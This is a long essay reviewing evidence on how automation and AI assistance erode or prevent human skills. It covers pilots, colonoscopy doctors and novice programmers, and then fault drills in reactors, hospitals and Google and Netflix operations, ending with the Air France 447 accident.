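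As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained well-learned control skills but had become significantly worse at skills such as recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps remained. Arthur and colleagues likewise found, more broadly, that people lose more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

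Pilots' manual control still gets rusty. Casner and colleagues say their findings resemble those of a 2010 study of airline pilots' manual handling and recent flying experience by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues. They say pilots in both studies were rusty but made few errors that mattered operationally.

Researchers can find both that manual control survives years of automation and that it suffers from a lack of recent practice, depending on how finely they measure it. Under the limits in the 747 experiment, a pilot who drifts nine knots either side of the assigned speed scores the same as one who holds it exactly. A finer measure could detect a decline well before the pilot exceeds those limits. Hand flying can therefore be worth practising, even though diagnosis needs practice more.

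### Mind-wandering while the automation flies

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something unrelated. With the autopilot on, 20 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. That share fell to 12 percent when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 7 percent without it.

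Mind-wandering was not significantly correlated with manual control errors. But pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Both correlations are imprecise because there were only 16 pilots; the 95 percent confidence interval for the navigation correlation is about 0.09 to 0.83.

Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight while the automation is on gradually lose the ability to keep track of the flight themselves. If so, supervising automation could be a form of practice, as long as the pilot works out what the computer should do next and checks that it does. Airlines already expect crews to do this, for example by estimating when to begin the descent and comparing their estimate with the computer's.

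But an easily distracted pilot might also navigate badly during the session without having lost any skill over the years. The researchers measured mind-wandering and performance in the same session, so they could not separate these explanations. Like Bainbridge, they doubted that people can simply learn to monitor better, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

They mainly recommend practising navigation and fault diagnosis more often, in flight or in recurrent training. They suggest that computer-based simulators might be good enough for this practice, which would make it much cheaper than practising stalls in a full flight simulator.

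### Doctors who lost their AI assistant for the day

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after, on days when the AI was off. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies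 after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), with a 95 percent interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Whether a patient had AI depended on the date, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the tool over the whole period. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the researchers allowed for age and sex. They could not fully allow for the reason for each colonoscopy,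 which was unknown for more than a third of patients. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

Margondai and colleagues summarise other criticisms of the study. It did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so a change in pace could explain the result. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although doctors might have missed more small growths while still finding the serious ones.

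Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have looked less carefully after getting used to a tool that marked growths for them, rather than forgotten how to find growths. Of the 1,382 colonoscopies the researchers counted after the tool arrived, the doctors did 648, or 47 percent, without AI. People with decades of experience who still do almost half their work unaided probably would not forget how to do it within three months. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

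Whether the doctors became less attentive or lost skill matters to anyone planning to require manual practice. If they had become less attentive, more unaided colonoscopies might not help, because they were already doing plenty. If they had lost skill, doing almost half of their colonoscopies without the tool was not enough to keep it. Either explanation would count against the idea that regular work without the tool is enough to maintain performance.

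### A follow-up in Norway

The same decline did not appear in a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

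The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the lining of the bowel) of 5 millimetres or more. Adenomas are one kind of polyp.

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

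The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the tool than before they had it.

The result is reassuring but does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval is compatible with a detection rate from about 23 to 31 percent after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so their extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

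Both studies could be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. They lost the tool for months, while the Polish doctors had it on some days but not others. Doctors who know that no help is coming may be more likely to return to careful searching than those who switch back and forth. Nobody has tested these explanations, but the last suggests that an occasional day without AI could be a poor guide to how people would cope with a long outage.

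### Programmers who never learned the skill

The doctors and airline pilots knew how to do the work before they had automation, but people who use AI while learning a job may never acquire the skill.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. The programmers had to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to use an AI chat assistant that could write complete solutions, while the other 26 had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, then took a quiz without AI.

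The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The paper also reports it as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both programs and four people in the other group did not.

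The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they show the separate scores only in a chart. A plausible reason for the pattern is that programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to solve them on their own. Error management training, which did well on new tasks in earlier experiments, relies on the same kind of experience.

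People used the assistant in very different ways. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six styles.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
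| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find faults or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Participants who asked for explanations or worked through their own errors scored about as well as the group without AI, while those who handed the coding or debugging to the AI scored far lower. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Someone who asks good questions might have learned more under any conditions, and someone who keeps asking the AI to fix errors may already be struggling. Showing whether the style of use itself makes the difference would require an experiment that assigns people to each style.

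The quiz came straight after a session of about half an hour, so the results do not show what people would remember months later. It also tested knowledge of one library, which is much less than a programmer needs when a large system fails. Shen and Tamkin expect a bigger effect from AI agents that do the work with less human input, which is plausible, but they tested only a chat assistant.

Unaided skill is hard to measure when people use AI despite being told not to. In two of the researchers' early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even after clearer instructions. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to make sure that people complied.

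Another experiment came closer to a real takeover. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built a web application, and the researchers then planted a fault by removing the code that made it wait for its data and undo a failed change. The application still appeared to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had built it with unrestricted AI help had not learned where to look for the fault. They tended to examine the buttons and other visible parts instead of the code that fetched the data.

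Working programmers may also be practising diagnosis differently without noticing much change. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they spent less time using a debugger to run code one line at a time, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. The survey did not test their skill, but if an AI tool does more of the reasoning behind each fix, a count of bugs fixed would overstate how much practice the person is getting.

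### Losing a skill and never forming one

The training someone needs depends on whether they have lost a skill or never had it. A pilot who once navigated by beacon may need only a short refresher, since it can build on the old training. A programmer who has always had AI write the code needs to learn the skill from the beginning.

The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had mastered manual control before they had much automation, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who get less manual training at the start. Bainbridge reported the same concern about later generations of plant operators.

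Experienced staff can also lose skills they never use. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Tapani Rinta-Kahila described research on a group of accountants who had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Tools do not always weaken their users' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite analyses of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem solving. A student using a calculator still decides what to calculate, but AI can take over that decision too. Margondai and colleagues leave open whether this makes AI different. The programming experiment suggests that it could, because the people who left the thinking to the assistant learned least.

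### What practice by hand can preserve

People probably keep the skills they use during practice. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director practises moving the controls. Turning off the flight director adds practice in reading the instruments and deciding what to do. But the pilot gets little practice at tracking the route or detecting faults while the flight management computer and the alerting system still do those jobs. An airline could therefore require many hours of hand flying and still have pilots who rarely diagnose a problem.

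The same would be true of a programmer who codes without AI one day a week. Writing routine code would help maintain fluency, and fixing any errors would give some practice in debugging. But programmers usually find their own fresh mistakes more easily than a fault deep in a system that someone else, or an AI, built. An organisation that wants people who can find that kind of fault should have them spend some of their unaided time looking for one.

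None of the studies described here randomly assigned experienced people to continue or stop unaided practice, then tested months later whether they could diagnose a new fault. The 747 experiment had no comparison group with a different amount of practice, and the Norwegian doctors all went through the same phases in the same order. Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, but their participants were new to the library and took the quiz the same day. Mori told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

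A useful trial would need at least three groups: one that does routine work by hand, one that spends the same time diagnosing faults, and one that keeps using the automation as usual. If the first group later controlled the system better than the third but was no better at diagnosing new faults, organisations would know that mandatory manual practice was preserving only some of the skills needed to take over.

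## Fault drills in control rooms, hospitals and software operations

People learn to diagnose faults by working on them, but suitable faults seldom occur in reactors, hospitals and large online services when they are needed for training. Organisations in these fields therefore stage faults for practice. Their drills involve whole teams, real procedures and sometimes live equipment, whereas most of the pilots in the simulator experiments worked alone.

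A drill can make staff better at handling faults, and it can expose weaknesses in the equipment or the organisation so that they can be fixed. These benefits are easy to confuse because a good drill tends to end with both a list of things to fix and a team that feels better prepared. The evidence that drills expose weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence that they make staff better at diagnosing faults.

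### A reactor leak that the procedures did not fit

American reactor crews follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the NRC, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) gave crews simulated emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover, to see whether crews needed to do more than read the steps and carry them out.

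The researchers built the scenarios with instructors at two plants and ran them on the plants' training simulators during regular requalification training. Up to 11 crews at each plant faced two emergencies, for a total of 38 cases. The crews knew that this was research on difficult emergencies and that nobody would grade them, but they did not know what would fail. A few crews included someone who knew the scenario, usually an instructor filling an empty place, and that person followed orders without offering opinions. The researchers videotaped the sessions and looked mainly for actions that no procedure step required.

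In one scenario, water from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system leaked through two closed valves into a low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. A relief valve on the low-pressure system opened and sent radioactive water to a tank inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. About three minutes into the event, the tank burst and set off radiation alarms in the containment. About two minutes later, a pipe in the low-pressure system broke in the auxiliary building, outside the containment, and set off alarms there too.

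The researchers had timed these events to mislead the crews. Because the containment alarms came early, the procedures sent crews to the instructions for a leak inside the containment. The plant had a separate procedure for the actual leak, but no step in these instructions led to it. Crews eventually reached a step that required them to find and isolate the leak but gave no guidance on how to do it. They had to use their knowledge of how the systems connect to infer that the radiation in both buildings had a single cause.

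### How the crews found the leak

The earliest clue was an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system, which sounded among many others just before the reactor shut down. Five of the 11 crews noticed it and then checked that system's readings, and four of those five identified a problem there early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four recognised the problem only after an instructor, playing an operator in the auxiliary building, phoned to report it or give a strong hint.

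One crew that missed the alarm never got the hint. Twenty-nine minutes after the shutdown, its supervisor gathered everyone and pointed out that the first alarm they remembered came from the tank inside the containment, so the leak probably led there. The crew studied pipework drawings and suspected a line that carries water away from the main pump seals. They checked that closing it would do no harm, then closed it. The reactor pressure kept falling, so they dropped that explanation.

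The supervisor then asked what the printed alarm log listed first, and it included the pressure alarm the crew had missed. An operator suggested that reactor water was flowing backwards through a series of one-way valves into the low-pressure system and escaping through its relief valve. After confirming that they did not need that system's pump for the moment, the crew decided to isolate it, more than 40 minutes after the shutdown. The successful trainee used much the same strategy in the invented plant.

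| What the 11 crews did | Crews |
|---|---|
| Noticed the first pressure alarm | 5 |
| Considered isolating the low-pressure system | 10 |
| Decided to isolate it straight away | 6 |
| Ended with one specific explanation for all the symptoms | 8 |
| Ended believing there were two separate leaks | 2 |
| Ended with only a vague idea of the problem | 1 |

Working in a team seems to have helped. Five crews started with an implausible explanation, and three later found a better one. In all three, someone other than the person who had proposed the first explanation came up with the better one. Three crews are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that testing people alone could underestimate how well a team would diagnose the same fault.

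Crews also had to understand why a procedure step existed. In one step, they had to check whether pressure in the steam generators was stable or rising, to detect a broken steam line. For six crews the pressure was falling, but only because they were cooling the plant. Answering literally would have sent them back to the start of the procedure. Five of the six treated the pressure as stable and went on. Their training had covered this point, so their response is better evidence that they remembered the purpose of the step than that they worked it out under stress.

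Crews did less well when the choice was entirely theirs. In another scenario, a relief valve kept leaking although its indicator read closed, and a written caution allowed crews to start emergency water injection by hand if conditions got worse. Most crews did not realise they had this discretion, and let conditions deteriorate until a more explicit criterion was met.

### What the reactor study can support

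Roth and colleagues conclude that crews need to reason about the plant even when they have good procedures. They accept that crews who followed the steps mechanically would eventually have reached actions that prevented severe damage to the reactor core, but point out that the plant would have deteriorated significantly first.

They estimate a failure rate of about 10 percent, because at least one crew in each scenario could not find the source of the problem, and they suggest that risk analysts might use this figure. The estimate is shaky, because one failure among 11 crews is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 41 percent, and three of the 11 crews in the leak scenario ended without a complete explanation.

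The study also did not compare different kinds of training. It is good evidence that licensed crews can reason their way through a related novel failure, but it cannot show whether that ability came from drills or from their education and years at the plant. The researchers sensibly recommend training with scenarios like these and teaching crews how the systems connect, what the crew is trying to protect and why the procedures follow their particular order, but they did not test this proposal.

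### Simulated patients in working hospitals

In situ simulation brings a simulated patient into the ward or emergency department where staff work, instead of sending staff to a training centre. Trainers write the scenario and decide how much warning to give. According to *GENESISS 2*, a review of this research, hospitals mostly use announced sessions for training and improvement projects, and unannounced ones to audit the system or assess performance against a benchmark. Unannounced sessions suit measures such as response time and who takes charge, because staff could prepare for these if they knew when the session would happen.

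In *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues staged unannounced cardiac arrests and recorded the resuscitation from the first contact with the patient. Every team faced the same scenario, a heart rhythm that an electric shock can treat. The researchers found almost one system error per session and judged that most of these errors harmed the treatment by delaying it, forcing staff to use an alternative or making them skip a step.

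The result is more striking because they had not designed the study to look for system errors. Hospital staff often rehearse cardiac arrest, so the emergency was familiar. The problems came from the real workplace, and a training centre with its own equipment might never have revealed them. Other hospitals run sessions specifically to find such problems. Couto, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training*, combined simulation with practice of individual tasks for 135 emergency staff. They expected each scenario to expose at least one latent safety threat, a hidden hazard that could harm a patient.

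Unannounced sessions are not clearly better than announced ones. *IN SITU* compared them in the emergency department of a major trauma centre, where 84 staff took part in 13 announced and five unannounced simulations. In interviews, staff said the simulations were good for patient safety but stressful, and they preferred to be warned. The measures of safety were similar for both kinds, except that more patients left without being seen after the unannounced sessions. With only five unannounced sessions, this difference could easily have another cause, such as a busy week.

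*GENESISS 2* also describes a comparison by Freund and colleagues, who gave some teams an hour's notice and others none. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought they had learned or how stressed they felt. But an hour may be too little warning to make much difference, and people's ratings of their own learning are a poor substitute for a test.

The same weakness affects much of the evidence on staff learning. *In-Situ Simulation in Interdisciplinary Family Practice Improves Response to In-Office Emergencies* reports that all participants felt confident afterwards about treating unresponsive patients and patients struggling to breathe, but confident people may still perform badly. It also reports that the sessions uncovered several latent safety threats, which the practice then dealt with. Those repairs are an improvement whatever the staff learned.

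It is unclear whether people learn more by training in their own workplace. *Design of simulation-based medical education* notes that non-randomised studies favour workplace training, but the few studies that compare settings directly do not confirm the advantage. A hospital that wants to find its own hidden hazards has good reason to hold drills on the ward, but a training room may work just as well for teaching diagnosis.

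### An earthquake drill at Google, from plan to review

Google began its disaster recovery tests, known as DiRT, in 2006. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* traces them to role-playing exercises by site reliability engineers, the people who keep the company's services running. Kripa Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes how she and her colleagues turned them into an annual multi-day event in which they deliberately break live systems and keep key experts and managers from helping.

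One of the larger drills was based on an imagined earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Krishnan describes the faults used in that drill and the general rules for planning and stopping tests.

A technical team designs the large tests and checks the smaller ones that individual departments write. Every test needs a review by people from several departments and a plan for reversing it. Staff can first try a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but the copy may be set up too differently from the real system for the result to mean much. If everyone knows a service would fail a test, staff can record the failure without running it, which avoids causing an outage to confirm a known problem. A coordination team then schedules the tests so that they do not interfere with each other.

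To create the fault, the testers took down a real data centre that held many of Google's internal systems. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations. This shortcut failed because the testers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus, which an earthquake would affect too.

Losing the data centre had consequences that many of the engineers had not anticipated. The systems that check people's identities failed, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency work, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that the outage had also affected. Krishnan says much more about what broke than about how anyone worked out why, so it is hard to judge how well the engineers diagnosed the failures.

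A command centre monitors everything during the tests. If something unforeseen happens, the technical experts there reverse the test or fix the problem. Krishnan gives no numerical limit at which a test must stop. An explicit limit, such as a certain share of customers' requests failing for two minutes, would prevent an organiser eager to see how the drill ends from letting it run too long.

After a drill, staff file the problems for repair, and Google had fixed several from the earthquake drill by the next test. The clearest improvement was in the use of the emergency communications plan. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

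That improvement matters in an emergency, but it comes from learning where a document is, which is a different skill from diagnosing a fault. In another test, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel for a long power cut and did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put the six-digit bill on a personal credit card. The drill exposed this gap in their knowledge and also gave them practice in improvising.

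### Replaying old outages

Google uses an exercise that takes fewer resources, a role-play of an outage called the Wheel of Misfortune. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* suggests basing it on past incidents. A game master who knows the answer describes the first symptoms, and the player says what to check or change. The game master then describes what the player would see, and another colleague may step in if the player gets stuck. The exercise doesn't put the live system at risk because nobody touches it.

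According to the Open Practice Library, a community site on working methods, the game gives engineers practice in debugging under stress, communicating and following the organisation's incident rules. The site provides no measurements of whether the game achieves these aims.

Role-play lets a player pursue a wrong explanation and find out why it is wrong. Mistakes served the same purpose in error management training. But the player learns at the start that something has failed, so the player doesn't practice noticing a failure. The game master also has to invent readings for every check the player thinks of, and those readings must be as consistent as the ones in a good plant simulator.

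Replaying a past outage gives newcomers better practice at handling novel failures than it gives veterans who lived through it, because the problem may be new to the newcomers. This is true unless the game master changes the cause while keeping the symptoms similar.

Google also has an exercise aimed more directly at knowledge-based reasoning. *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, its chapter on training new engineers, warns against teaching them only through procedures and checklists. In one class, students imagine that the whole Google News team has vanished on a cruise and that they must keep the service running without them. The students trace a web request through the company's systems and diagram how the parts connect. The instructors then challenge them to find another route into the system, so that they discover their first assumption was too narrow.

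Afterwards, each student does the same for a system they will look after and shows the diagram to a senior engineer, who may find that their own understanding is out of date. The class teaches the kind of system knowledge that helped people in the experiments by Kieras and Bovair. Google also recommends giving students small, realistic breakages to fix with the real monitoring tools, so that they practise searching for faults. It bases this advice on its own experience and does not compare engineers who took the class with those who did not.

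### Chaos engineering

Netflix instead made failure part of ordinary operations. In 2010 it created Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down parts of its cloud service at random (InfoQ, 2025). It later added programs that introduce delays or simulate the loss of a whole zone of data centres. In 2014 it introduced Failure Injection Testing, which passes information about a simulated failure through its systems and lets engineers control more precisely where the failure occurs.

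This practice became known as chaos engineering. In a typical experiment, engineers define normal service, predict that it will continue despite a particular fault, inject the fault and compare the result with the prediction. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether the service keeps working, and it need not test anyone's skill.

When a chaos engineering experiment goes well, the software recovers automatically and nobody has to diagnose anything. Engineers may learn a lot from designing the experiment and from its failures. But Bainbridge's irony about successful automation applies too, because as chaos engineering removes weaknesses, staff have fewer faults to work on.

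Some companies involve people in the exercise through game days, in which a team responds to a simulated failure as if it were real. Slack, the messaging company, ran more than twenty, and their organiser writes in O'Reilly's book on the subject that the exercises revealed vulnerabilities and changed the plans of many engineering teams. These results do not show whether anyone at Slack became faster or more accurate at finding the cause of a failure.

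### Recent evidence on engineers' diagnosis

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled this gap. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) draws on 50 blog posts, talks and similar sources by practitioners, and on workshops about the findings with the chip maker NXP Semiconductors. The practitioners said that many efforts focus on technical systems and overlook the organisation, and that game days are increasingly used to improve communication within teams. These accounts are useful for understanding what companies do and why, but they are still testimony from people who run the exercises.

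Google similarly claims, in a 2023 presentation, that DiRT builds "muscle memory" and so reduces the time needed to bring real incidents under control. That time would be a good outcome to measure, and a company as large as Google must have plenty of incident records, but the presentation gives no figures to support this. "Muscle memory" also describes a practised response better than it describes working out an unfamiliar fault.

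The evidence that recognising old faults helps is firmer. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites research in which linking a new incident to related past ones reduced the effort of dealing with it. Engineers who have seen a kind of fault before identify it from its symptoms and check the likely cause directly, while a newcomer would investigate from first principles. Replaying past outages should help people build these rule-based responses, though it may help little with an outage that resembles an old one but has a different cause.

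Automation is taking over more of the diagnosis. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* describes AI agents that investigate incidents using the same logs and measurements as a human engineer. *ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models to automate chaos engineering, including the analysis of why a test failed. This could make finding weaknesses in a system much less work. But engineers who only read its explanations would get little practice at diagnosis, so a company could run more drills and still have staff who are worse at it.

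### Disruption, risk and stress

Drills on live systems can do harm. Krishnan says that DiRT takes hundreds of people away from their normal work for several days and has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. She recommends starting with small, safe tests and expanding the programme from there. In an emergency department, a drill could lead a patient to give up waiting, which is a strong reason for trainers to cancel a session when the department is under pressure. Reactor crews can practise on a simulator, where mistakes pose no risk to the plant.

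The drills also strain staff. Tom Limoncelli, writing from the point of view of someone being tested, called DiRT a "week of hell" in Everything Sysadmin's *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google* (2012). His tone was cheerful, but Business Insider described the mood during the drills as angry and tense.

Some stress is useful if it resembles that of a real emergency, but too much can interfere with learning. *GENESISS 2* warns that staff may feel judged by their colleagues or feel that the drill adds to an already heavy workload. It recommends briefing staff beforehand on the session's aims. A briefing just before the drill spoils the surprise, but trainers could hold it weeks earlier and explain that drills will happen, how staff can stop one and what managers will do with the results.

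Krishnan thinks drills work only where managers focus on fixing the error and do not reprimand people for failures of complex systems. The FAA also wants surprise training to carry no penalty.

### Can a drill include a fault that nobody foresaw?

Bainbridge's point about unknown faults is also the main objection to drills, because somebody has to imagine a fault before planting it. The reactor researchers chose which valves would leak, and Google's testers chose an earthquake. Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly selected parts of the service, but people chose shutdowns as the type of failure. Anyone who trains on such faults might learn to handle only those the designers thought of.

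Supporters of chaos engineering make a similar complaint about ordinary failure testing. In an O'Reilly book on the subject, they write that such tests break a system in a preconceived way and check only a property that engineers already had in mind. They regard chaos engineering as experimentation, which produces new knowledge. Engineers choose the fault, but the interactions between the system's parts can then surprise even the people who built it.

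This reply is strongest for drills on live systems. In a flight simulator, somebody has to program how the aircraft responds to each fault, but Google's testers did not have to program the identity checks to fail. The dependency already existed in the real system, and many of the engineers did not know about it. The hospital study by Stærk and colleagues also supports the reply, since an ordinary cardiac arrest repeatedly exposed errors that nobody had planted.

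In the reactor simulator, the researchers had planted a leak through one pair of valves, but most crews blamed a backward flow through other valves. The instructors judged that explanation at least as plausible, and in several sessions they ended the leak when a crew acted on it. Designers can therefore learn from a drill that the symptoms they chose fit more than one fault.

The evidence does not show how often drills reveal something new, because Krishnan picked memorable examples and does not count the tests that revealed nothing. She reports that staff resolved most scenarios in the latest exercise "painlessly", which could mean that Google's systems had improved or that the testers were running out of surprising ideas. The surprises also tend to be closely related to the planted fault. Shutting down a data centre helps staff find out what depends on it, but is unlikely to reveal a program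 that has been slowly corrupting customers' records. Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* says that its engineers' understanding of failures developed as they experienced new kinds of outage, so real incidents still taught them about faults they had not imagined.

When a drill has an unplanned consequence, it may give participants the best available practice for a novel failure, because the organisers do not know the answer either. But only the people present get that practice, because once engineers repair the weakness or write a procedure for it, the next team will face a failure with a known response or none at all. The same happened with the reactor leak. By the time the researchers published their study, newer emergency guidelines already included a direct route to the right procedure.

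The reply is therefore a sound defence of drills as a way to find unknown weaknesses in a system, but its claim that drills prepare people for the next unknown weakness is unproven. Organisations that already run drills could test that claim by recording how quickly and accurately each team explains a drill's unplanned consequences, then checking whether teams with more drill experience do better.

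## What accidents and successful recoveries show about training

Real emergencies involve faults that no instructor chose, and investigators can often reconstruct what the crew did second by second. Comparing what a crew had practised with what it faced is therefore a useful check on training, though a much less controlled one than an experiment. Of the three airline flights compared here, two crashed, and the third landed safely despite damage that the aircraft's designers had not expected.

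### Air France 447: what the pilots had practised

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described the pilots' training and last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

All three pilots had practised losing reliable airspeed in an A330 simulator within the previous 15 months. The copilot who was flying had practised it only four months earlier, so forgetting is not the obvious explanation for what went wrong. The exercise had little in common with the emergency apart from the false airspeed.

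| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb, shortly after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Flight controls | Normal mode | Degraded mode, with less protection against a stall |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot disconnection, a series of system messages, stall warnings |
| Preparation | A briefing on false airspeeds | None |

Air France and Airbus chose this scenario because pilots cannot practise a procedure in every phase of flight, and an error near the ground leaves the least room to recover. The exercise taught pilots to set the pitch and thrust for a climb after take-off, but it gave them no practice in handling the aircraft gently in thin air or in picking out the airspeed problem among other alarms.

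Their stall training was older. The BEA lists stall exercises for the two copilots only in their original courses on the smaller A320, in 1998 and 2004. Their later A330 and A340 courses covered only the differences between the aircraft. Of the three pilots, only the captain had a high-altitude stall exercise on record, from a course on another aircraft type that he completed in 1990. He was on his rest break when the autopilot disconnected.

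The copilot who was flying had made eight take-offs and seven landings in the previous three months, well above the American minimum of three of each, but this practice had little to do with the skill he was about to need.

### Air France 447: what they faced

At 2:10 a.m. ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat took over. He moved the controls sharply from side to side to stop the aircraft rolling, and he pulled the nose up. His colleague said, "we've lost the speeds", and began reading out the messages on the screen. The colleague then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

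Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot selected take-off thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell for more than three minutes. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and none of the three pilots identified the stall.

The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first, and it was right again before the continuous stall warning began. By then the failure the pilots had rehearsed was nearly over, and they were entering a stall at high altitude. There is no record that the two copilots had practised this.

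The first failure appears to have needed little correction. In the investigators' simulation, without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed only slightly. The BEA attributes the size of his first reaction to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practical training in high-altitude flight. It finds it harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick, but offers several possibilities, including that he was concentrating on the roll or acting on an earlier wish to climb.

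The pilot's use of take-off thrust at the stall warning resembles the older stall training that the FAA has since dropped, but we cannot tell from the recordings whether he was following it. He also failed to lower the nose, the first step in recovering from a stall. This is less surprising given Landman's stall experiment, in which many pilots left out that step minutes after practising it.

The aircraft's design made the stall harder to recognise. Three seconds after the disconnection, the message screen showed nothing that pointed to an airspeed problem. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a crew to think the main danger was flying too fast. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and when it came back it was set for a climb.

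The stall warning was even more misleading. It stopped when the angle of attack became so extreme that the computers rejected the readings. When the copilot finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A crew that had not understood the stall could easily conclude that pushing the nose down was wrong, although it was the correct action.

### Crews that lost their airspeed and landed safely

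The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and the stall warning sounded on nine. Every aircraft stayed within its safe range of speeds and attitudes. Yet the BEA found no sign that any of these crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, or even the few steps of it that pilots are supposed to memorize. Four crews did not identify the problem.

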